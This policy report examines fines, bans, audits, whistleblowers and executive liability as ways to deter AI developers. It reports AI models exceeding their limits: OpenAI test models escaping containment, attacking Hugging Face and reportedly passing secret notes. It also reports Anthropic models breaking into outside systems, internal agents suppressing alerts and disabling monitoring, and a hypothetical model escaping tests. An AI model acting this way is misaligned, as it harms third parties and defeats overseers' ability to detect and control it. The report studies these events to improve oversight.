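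Making a company surrender its profits is less of a deterrent than it sounds. In the earlier example, a company that expects to gain $1 billion has an 80% chance of keeping the money. If the state catches it and takes the whole billion, the company is no worse off than if it had obeyed. To deter the company, the state would also have to impose a fine of more than $4 billion, which is only a fifth less than the $5 billion the state would need if it didn't take the profits.

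A ban on sales can cost a company much more than a fine. OpenAI would lose roughly $2.5 billion in revenue, more than 3% of its turnover, if officials took all its products off the market for 18 days, about as long as Anthropic's two models were under export controls in June. The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend one in an emergency.

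But a sanction this severe may be hard to use because it would also hurt customers who depend on the model. Hospitals or software companies might lose a tool they need because its developer filed a report late. Officials who expect that harm may do nothing, and a company that knows this will take the threat less seriously. A moderate fine that a regulator imposes every time can deter more than a ban that no one expects it to use.

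### Dependence on AI companies

Governments may also hesitate to punish companies that bring in a lot of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. If a long court battle drove OpenAI elsewhere, it would hurt California.

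California sued anyway, which is fairly strong evidence that dependence does not always protect a company. That dependence may have had more influence earlier, when legislators were writing the rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry opposition, as KQED notes. CSIS finds the same pattern elsewhere, with the strictest state bills failing and modest ones that resemble what companies already do becoming law. A company that has kept the fine down to $1 million has less need for lenient enforcement.

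### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also punish a company for political reasons. In the main example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

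Courts have disagreed about whether this was legitimate. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

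The Pentagon is entitled to choose its suppliers, and a military that relies on a model has reason to worry if the developer can change the model's behavior. But the designation went further than declining to renew a contract, and it followed a company's attempt to limit dangerous uses of its product. Whatever the courts decide, other developers have seen that they can lose government business by insisting on a safety restriction. In the formula, that loss is a penalty for keeping a commitment, and it counteracts the small fines states impose for breaking one.

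OpenAI also says that California has singled it out. The complaint has some merit, since Bonta has not sued Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from tests and broken into three outside organisations. However, prosecutors with limited staff often start with the case they consider most serious, and Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The choice of OpenAI doesn't look partisan either. Bonta is a Democrat, and all fifteen signatories of the letter demanding action over the same attack are Republicans (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

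A company is less likely to escape punishment by being important to one state if several enforcers can sue it. Iowa's budget, for example, does not depend on OpenAI's investors. Having several enforcers also makes it more likely that at least one official will sue to win votes, though that official would still have to persuade a judge. Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so if a future one chose not to, nobody else could collect the fine.

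## Who would find out that a developer had broken the rules?

Even an enormous fine deters nobody if violations stay secret. A regulator that punishes 20% of violations needs a penalty of about $5 billion to outweigh a $1 billion gain. If it discovered a tenth as many violations, and so punished only 2%, the penalty would have to be about $50 billion, roughly a year's revenue for OpenAI.

A regulator could learn of a violation mainly from the developer's own report, an outside auditor, an evaluator stationed inside the company, or an employee who speaks up. If each of these caught 30% of violations (an invented figure) independently of the others, 24% (0.7^4) would escape all four. In practice they overlap, so more would escape, because auditors and evaluators rely largely on records that the developer keeps. If nobody at the company recorded an incident, all four may miss it.

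### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI's models shows how long it can take people to learn of such incidents. In the summer of 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the trouble began with a test on 7 May. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations later found that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack.

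| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Engineers noticed unusual traffic | Some OpenAI staff, who did not understand what it meant |
| 4 July | OpenAI had an internal security incident | OpenAI |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported the intrusion | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

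Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack first. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had attacked another company until it saw this disclosure. It then connected the attack with its own incident of 4 July. A victim with weaker defences might have noticed nothing, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

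After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had apparently not noticed these incidents until it searched for them.

### Reports from the developer

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and report less. Legislators can correct this by requiring developers to look for incidents, as OpenAI proposed to California in August. But monitoring can fail too. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had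 been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

A developer that discovers its own violation may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, and the fine is $100 million whether the company reports itself or is caught. Reporting costs the company $100 million for certain, while silence costs it $20 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, a legislature would have to cut the fine for companies that report by more than 80%, or add a fine of more than $400 million for concealment.

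US aviation officials have long reduced the penalty for people who report their own violations. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system and removes names before sharing anything. The Federal Aviation Administration may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it normally imposes no fine or suspension. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Airlines can also avoid fines if they disclose a violation before the regulator learns of it and then fix the cause.

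An AI version could cover near misses, such as a model that escapes from a test and does no damage. OpenAI's engineers could have described the odd traffic in May to a neutral body without risking punishment for themselves or the company. The body's staff might have recognised the pattern if other developers had sent in similar reports. Immunity would have to depend on reporting quickly, or companies would wait to see whether anyone noticed. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, so a rule like the one for airlines might not have protected it. Victims could still be allowed to sue a company that had immunity from fines.

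California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not give immunity to the developers that file them. The exemption spares a company some embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a developer told the state with what they know from elsewhere.

### Investigators with and without subpoenas

Someone also has to check that a company's account is complete. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Congress gave the board the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. The board cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hold back.

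The US government tried to copy this arrangement for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which started in 2022, had no subpoena power and was based on an executive order instead of a statute. It could still do good work when companies cooperated, and in 2024 it published a detailed account of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service that identified failures at Microsoft that had made it possible. The NTSB has survived for almost sixty years under presidents of both parties, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the cyber board by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone companies.

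No public body with the NTSB's powers investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first explained the attack's origins in a talk at a security conference in August and promised a written account later. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A board with its own budget would not need the company under investigation to pay for its tools.

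Subpoenas do not guarantee full answers, as California says it found with OpenAI, but specialist investigators would at least know better what to ask for. The FRONTIER Act would create an office to collect incident reports but would not give it subpoena power.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors can find violations that a company doesn't report, but the company usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor who finds too much may lose a client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

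Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings.

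All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, which lasted two years. The economists chose half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to accept an auditor assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements, with a 20% chance of a check.
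4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their reports were.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the agency also took measurements at a random sample of these plants, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with the true levels under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the figures they reported were just below it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% really did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, the rate of false passes fell by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

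Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

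The economists introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, though this evidence did not come from the random assignment.

### Auditors that AI companies choose

AI developers will soon be audited under a system close to Gujarat's old one. Six companies will hire their own outside auditors under the White House accord and have set January dates for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies would also hire the auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 and the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations.

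AI auditors face the same pressure as pollution auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, but it needs access and computing credits, which a company could withhold. Nobody has measured how often AI auditors report falsely, though, and a well-known research group has more reputation to lose than a pollution auditor who charges $200.

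A regulator could adopt Gujarat's central pool fairly easily by charging every large developer a fee and paying the auditors itself. The pool might matter more for AI, because an auditor with only five possible clients cannot easily replace one it loses. Random assignment would need some exceptions, since few organisations have the skills to do the audits and some have close ties to a particular developer.

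Checking the auditors' work would be harder for AI than for factories, where a second team can measure emissions again a couple of weeks later. Nobody can measure a model's safety as a single number, but a second team could still confirm many facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised, and could repeat a test on a saved copy of the model. Spot checks would often miss rare events. If each of the four incidents that Anthropic found took up one transcript, an auditor who read a random 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore need to be able to search all the records.

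Industrial plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because honest audits revealed their emissions to a regulator that punished serious violations. More honest AI audits would have less effect on developers if the maximum penalty were a $1 million fine.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see problems that an auditor on a yearly visit would miss. Amodei also wants them to report incidents, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, the evaluators work for private organisations and cannot order an AI company to do anything.

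Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's October study of AI research at the company. Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

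Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Its $1 billion contract with Accenture may conflict with that principle. The contract is worth about $200 million a year, less than half a percent of Accenture's revenue, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose it. But the people whose jobs depend on the contract might be less willing to risk it.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards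 would detect this. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

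Evaluators working on these terms might well have missed the warning signs in May. A team with a fixed question about one training run would have had little reason to examine odd traffic in another test. If an engineer had mentioned the traffic in conversation, the team would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing. Evaluators who could read every incident log would have had a better chance of noticing the signs, but OpenAI's own engineers saw the traffic and did not realise what it meant.

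### The report to Governor Newsom

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. In November, California's Government Operations Agency proposed compulsory oversight. Under its proposal, the state would set minimum standards, and outside organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

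California would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the organisations would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because a company could keep details from its rivals but not from the state. It would work only if the state hired people who could understand the findings.

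The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors to companies, as Gujarat did. Its plan does not seem to include a central pool, since CalMatters describes a proposed surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment cannot show whether assignment works without the pool. A company that could not choose its auditor would still have some leverage if it could negotiate the fee.

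The proposals need legislation, and lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December. California has started with SB 813, which requires the state to certify verification organisations by January 2028, and Newsom has told agencies to implement it faster. Last year, by contrast, legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. The yearly audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the new profession time to grow. According to Kornbluh, a bill in Congress from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would let the government choose the testers who would examine a model before its developer released it or used it widely in-house.

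### Whistleblowers

Employees matter most when a company knows about a violation and hides it, because they may know which documents the company has kept from an auditor. But employees can report only what they recognise. OpenAI's engineers had nothing to report in May because they did not understand what they were seeing.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers to the Attorney General or federal officials, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who only maintains the computers might not be protected. A July 2025 version of the bill also covered contractors, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The report to Newsom recommends covering contractors again, adding former employees, and shortening the deadline for companies' own incident reports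 from 15 days to 48 hours. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut has adopted a narrower law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident but would not stop a developer from firing an employee who did so.

Protection against dismissal may not be enough, because many employees own shares. Kornbluh writes that if Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, hundreds of its employees would each have more than $100 million. Employment law can't stop the share price from falling when investors hear an allegation. Governments can offer a reward to offset the loss, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties in large cases. But 30% of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, and an employee with $100 million in shares would lose $500,000 if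 the price fell by half a percent.

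## Can named executives be held personally responsible?

Even when a regulator fines a company, the people who chose to break the rule may lose very little, because the shareholders pay. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears $10,000 of a $1 million fine, and could gain far more than that from an early release. In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) recalled the US Supreme Court's 1943 observation that Congress did not want companies to treat criminal penalties as a "license fee".

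Large companies also spread decisions so widely that no one person is responsible for them. One team designs a test, another interprets the results and a committee approves the release. If the model causes damage, each can honestly say that someone else decided. In June a Financial Times columnist, writing in The Irish Times, called for owners, managers and officials to face civil and criminal penalties for damage caused by AI.

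In other industries, the law can hold executives personally responsible, although prosecutors seldom pursue an executive unless they think that person knew about the violation. No frontier AI law now in force appears to make a named executive personally responsible for a model's safety.

### Four legal models

| Model | Who is liable, and for what | Sanction | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of accounts (US, 2002) | A chief executive or finance chief who knowingly certifies false accounts | Up to 20 years in prison | Prosecutors usually add the charge to a fraud case |
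| Responsible corporate officer (US, since 1943) | A manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to | Usually a fine or up to a year in prison | Occasional cases, mostly in food and medicine |
| Senior managers regime (UK finance, since 2016) | A senior manager who did not take reasonable steps in their own area | A fine or a ban from the industry | A few fines |
| Crimes of senior managers (UK, 2023 and 2026) | The company, when a senior manager commits a crime within their authority | Conviction and a fine for the company; a separate prosecution for the manager | No cases under the 2023 rule by May 2026 |

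After Enron and WorldCom published false accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify in writing that its financial reports fairly present its condition. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*.

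The signature makes it harder for executives to claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility. But it has added little to criminal cases, because prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. In the first major trial, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, even though several of its former finance chiefs had admitted fraud. A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the certification charge a variation on the fraud charge, since a jury that believed Scrushy knew about the fraud would probably have convicted him of both. Civil cases are easier. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint against a chief executive who had allegedly signed the certificate without reading it.

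A similar AI law could make a chief executive certify that the company had followed its safety framework. This would work well for simple facts, such as whether staff ran a promised test, but less well for vague promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI executive who sincerely accepted the company's lenient reading of its framework could have signed without lying.

### Rats in a Baltimore warehouse

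Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be convicted without proof that they knew of the violation. The main case concerns John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to Park about unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and a colleague assured him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found contaminated food. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

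The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Burger wrote that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. An executive can argue that they were powerless to do either, but must offer some evidence. Prosecutors then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive did have the power. The Court had set out the basic principle in *Dotterweich* (1943), when it upheld the conviction of the head of a company that shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs.

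Later defendants have received heavier sentences than Park did. Executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin, and in 2011 three former executives of the device maker Synthes received prison sentences of five to nine months over an illegal test of bone cement, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011). Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an egg company behind a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people. Each got three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. An appeals court voted two to one to uphold the sentences, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the National Law Review's *Petition to Supreme Court Denied DeCosters Strict Criminal Liability*.

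Prosecutors use the doctrine less broadly than the law allows. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* reviewed ten years of prosecutions and found that the government had mostly pursued officers it accused of knowing about the violation, some of whom had allegedly taken part in it.

The doctrine depends on statutes that punish a violation without proof of awareness, so courts could not simply extend it to AI. If Congress passed such a statute, a prosecutor could treat the attack on Hugging Face much like the rats in Baltimore. OpenAI's engineers had noticed odd traffic in May, so the prosecutor would ask which executive had the authority to secure the test environment. That executive might claim to have been powerless because nobody knew how to contain such models. But OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and the prosecutor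 could ask why it hadn't run the tests that way.

### TSB's former chief information officer

Since 2016, UK banks have had to assign important responsibilities to particular senior managers and tell the regulators who holds them. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

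Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed almost immediately, and all the bank's branches had problems. TSB did not fully recover until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress and £48.65 million in fines, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of its two regulators.

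The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what Abarca did wrong. About two weeks before the move, the contractor, which belonged to TSB's parent company, wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter relied partly on assurances from the contractor's own suppliers, some of which had caveats, and parts of it described work the contractor expected to do rather than work it had finished. Abarca told the board that the contractor was ready, but he had not checked whether it had questioned its suppliers' assurances, and the board never saw the letter. The regulator fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

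Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of TSB's and came almost five years after the failure. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time. But the regulator's test would suit AI well. The regulator asked what a reasonable person in Abarca's job would have checked, and did not have to show that he had lied or knew the platform would fail. A release decision often depends on similar assurances, for example that a safety team has finished its tests or that a contractor has sealed off a test environment.

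The regulator acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, but that did not excuse his carelessness in accepting the contractor's word in April. Under the same regime, the regulators also fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

These rules already cover AI that banks use. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that the regulators considered a separate responsibility for AI but decided that whoever runs a business area is responsible for the AI in it. The manager in charge of a bank's lending could therefore face a personal fine for relying carelessly on a model, but nobody at the company that developed the model holds an equivalent post.

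### When a manager's crime becomes the company's

English law traditionally made small companies much easier to convict than large ones. To convict a company of most crimes, prosecutors had to show that its "directing mind and will", in practice a board member or someone with similar control, had committed the offence. In a large company, the people who made the relevant decision often ranked lower.

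Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023 and for all other crimes from 29 June 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a company is also guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. Benson, Good and colleagues (2026), in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, think the definition could include the heads of divisions and regions.

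The new rule makes the company liable for the manager's crime, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Prosecutors who also want to punish the manager have to charge them separately. It is uncertain whether anyone will use the rule. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

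The rule also requires a human to have committed a crime. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a senior manager who directs staff to hack into a competitor's computers. Nobody directed OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that an AI system is not a manager and has no guilty mind. There may therefore be no crime to attribute to the company. Slabe proposes a new corporate offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions.

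Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects that, over the long term, AI will change the law until managers' personal fault hardly matters. That seems plausible for harm that nobody in the company could have foreseen. But people still decide whether to remove a model's safeguards for a test, or to release it despite a warning, and the law can hold them responsible for those decisions.

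### Does personal liability change behaviour?

The effect of these laws is hard to measure because each one applied to a whole industry at once, leaving few similar managers to compare. Some of the best evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England. New marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. A banker who had married earlier therefore stood to lose more if his bank failed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared the two groups in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). Banks whose managers had married after the change took on more debt, were more likely to violate lending rules and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

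This is fairly strong evidence that people take fewer risks when they could lose their own money. It is weaker evidence that fines or prison would have the same effect, because those bankers owed the money if the bank failed, whereas a regulator or prosecutor has to build a case against an executive.

The evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies adjusted their profits less through accounting choices and more through real business decisions, such as cutting spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The researchers could not separate the effect of the certificate from the effects of the scandals and the act's other provisions. Similarly, if executives had to certify that released AI models were safe, developers might take more risks with models they used only internally.

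When the UK's banking regulator evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, though they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. In a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the clearest effects where governments combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. Personal liability for AI executives would therefore probably work better alongside the audits and incident reports that lawmakers are already considering than in place of them.

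### He Jiankui and Joe Sullivan

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

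The sentence probably discouraged imitators, but nobody can say how much, because scientists had already condemned the experiment and few wanted to repeat it. The case was also unusually easy to prosecute. He had led a small team and publicly announced what he had done. By contrast, hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and releasing one is generally legal.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole personal information about 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The FTC was already investigating the company's security. Uber treated the theft as a "bug bounty", a reward companies pay researchers for finding flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security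 chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. In June 2026 he was still asking the Supreme Court to review it, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

Sullivan was convicted of concealing the breach, not of allowing it. American prosecutors could use the same laws against an AI executive who hid an escaped model from a federal investigation. They would find it much harder to prosecute an executive who carelessly approved a dangerous test and then reported the results honestly.

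### A named owner for each decision

The four legal models mostly assign blame after a failure. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI developers record by name who is responsible for each consequential decision before acting on it. Someone whose pay does not depend on the decision would challenge it beforehand, and someone would have the power to stop it. The company would already have used or tested that power.

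The record would cover earlier decisions as well as the release, including which incidents staff had classed as minor. If OpenAI had followed this rule in May, someone might have had to sign their name to the judgement that the odd traffic was unimportant, and might have looked at it more carefully.

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model on 1 March and names Ruth Hallam, its head of products, as the owner of the launch decision.

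1. On 2 February the safety team reports that the model got out of its test environment in 3 of 400 runs.
2. On 9 February a reviewer recommends in writing that the company wait three weeks, fix the environment and repeat the test.
3. On 12 February Hallam rejects the recommendation. She writes that the model escaped with a software tool that customers will not have.
4. On 20 February staff rehearse shutting the model down while an outsider watches. They take 50 minutes, although the target is 15. Hallam postpones the launch until a second rehearsal succeeds.
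5. The company releases the model on 10 March. In April it breaks into another company's computers, and staff shut it down within 12 minutes.

A review would then examine how Hallam made the decision as well as how it turned out. The record would count in her favor if she had good evidence that customers would not have the tool, even though she was wrong, and against her if she had never checked. A public summary would name Hallam and report that she had overridden a challenge. An outside supervisor would see the full record. The reviewer's name would not be published, so that junior staff could object without fear.

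If Hallam had accepted the three-week delay, the company would have reported one decision that changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of such decisions more informative than the number of emergency stops. Frequent stops might mean that supervisors are alert, or that the company keeps making bad decisions.

At first, the proposal asks companies only to publish this information, which one developer could do without waiting for its rivals or slowing down. Later, contracts would give outsiders the power to stop a release, and legislation would bind companies that refused to sign. The first stage would not punish anyone, so even if the review found that Hallam had been careless, her employer could leave her in the job. The proposal accepts that such a record makes people explain themselves but does not hold them accountable unless it can lead to consequences.

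The record could be much more powerful when combined with one of the four legal models. It could show what an executive knew before signing a certificate, who had the authority to prevent a violation, and what steps a manager took. Company lawyers may therefore advise against keeping it, since prosecutors and injured people could demand it in court. Reviewers who expected that might write blander objections. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted it. The paper lists fifty older practices that resemble its measures, from referees to aircraft black boxes, but offers them as illustrations rather than proof.

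### What AI laws demand of individuals

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose fines on companies, and the main duties in these laws do not require a named executive to certify a safety plan and be held personally responsible if it is false. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer, because it calls for developers to divide responsibility for serious risks among their managers, but it sets no penalty for a manager who neglects that responsibility.

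California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance. It would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. Legislators could revive the signature requirement without revisiting the rest of the bill.

The prison terms in the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill would apply to whoever broke the rule, so prosecutors would still have to work out afterwards who made the decision. Neither penalty depends on the company naming a responsible officer in advance.

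Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require an online service to name a senior manager, but only when it demands information from the company. If the company fails to comply with the demand, that manager commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Company officers can also be liable for offences that happen with their consent or connivance or through their neglect, according to RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*.

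The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend many of these rules to AI services to cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit certain crimes. A named manager might therefore have to answer Ofcom's questions about abusive images, but probably not about a model that escaped from a test. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by the end of December, unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

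### Scapegoats and silence

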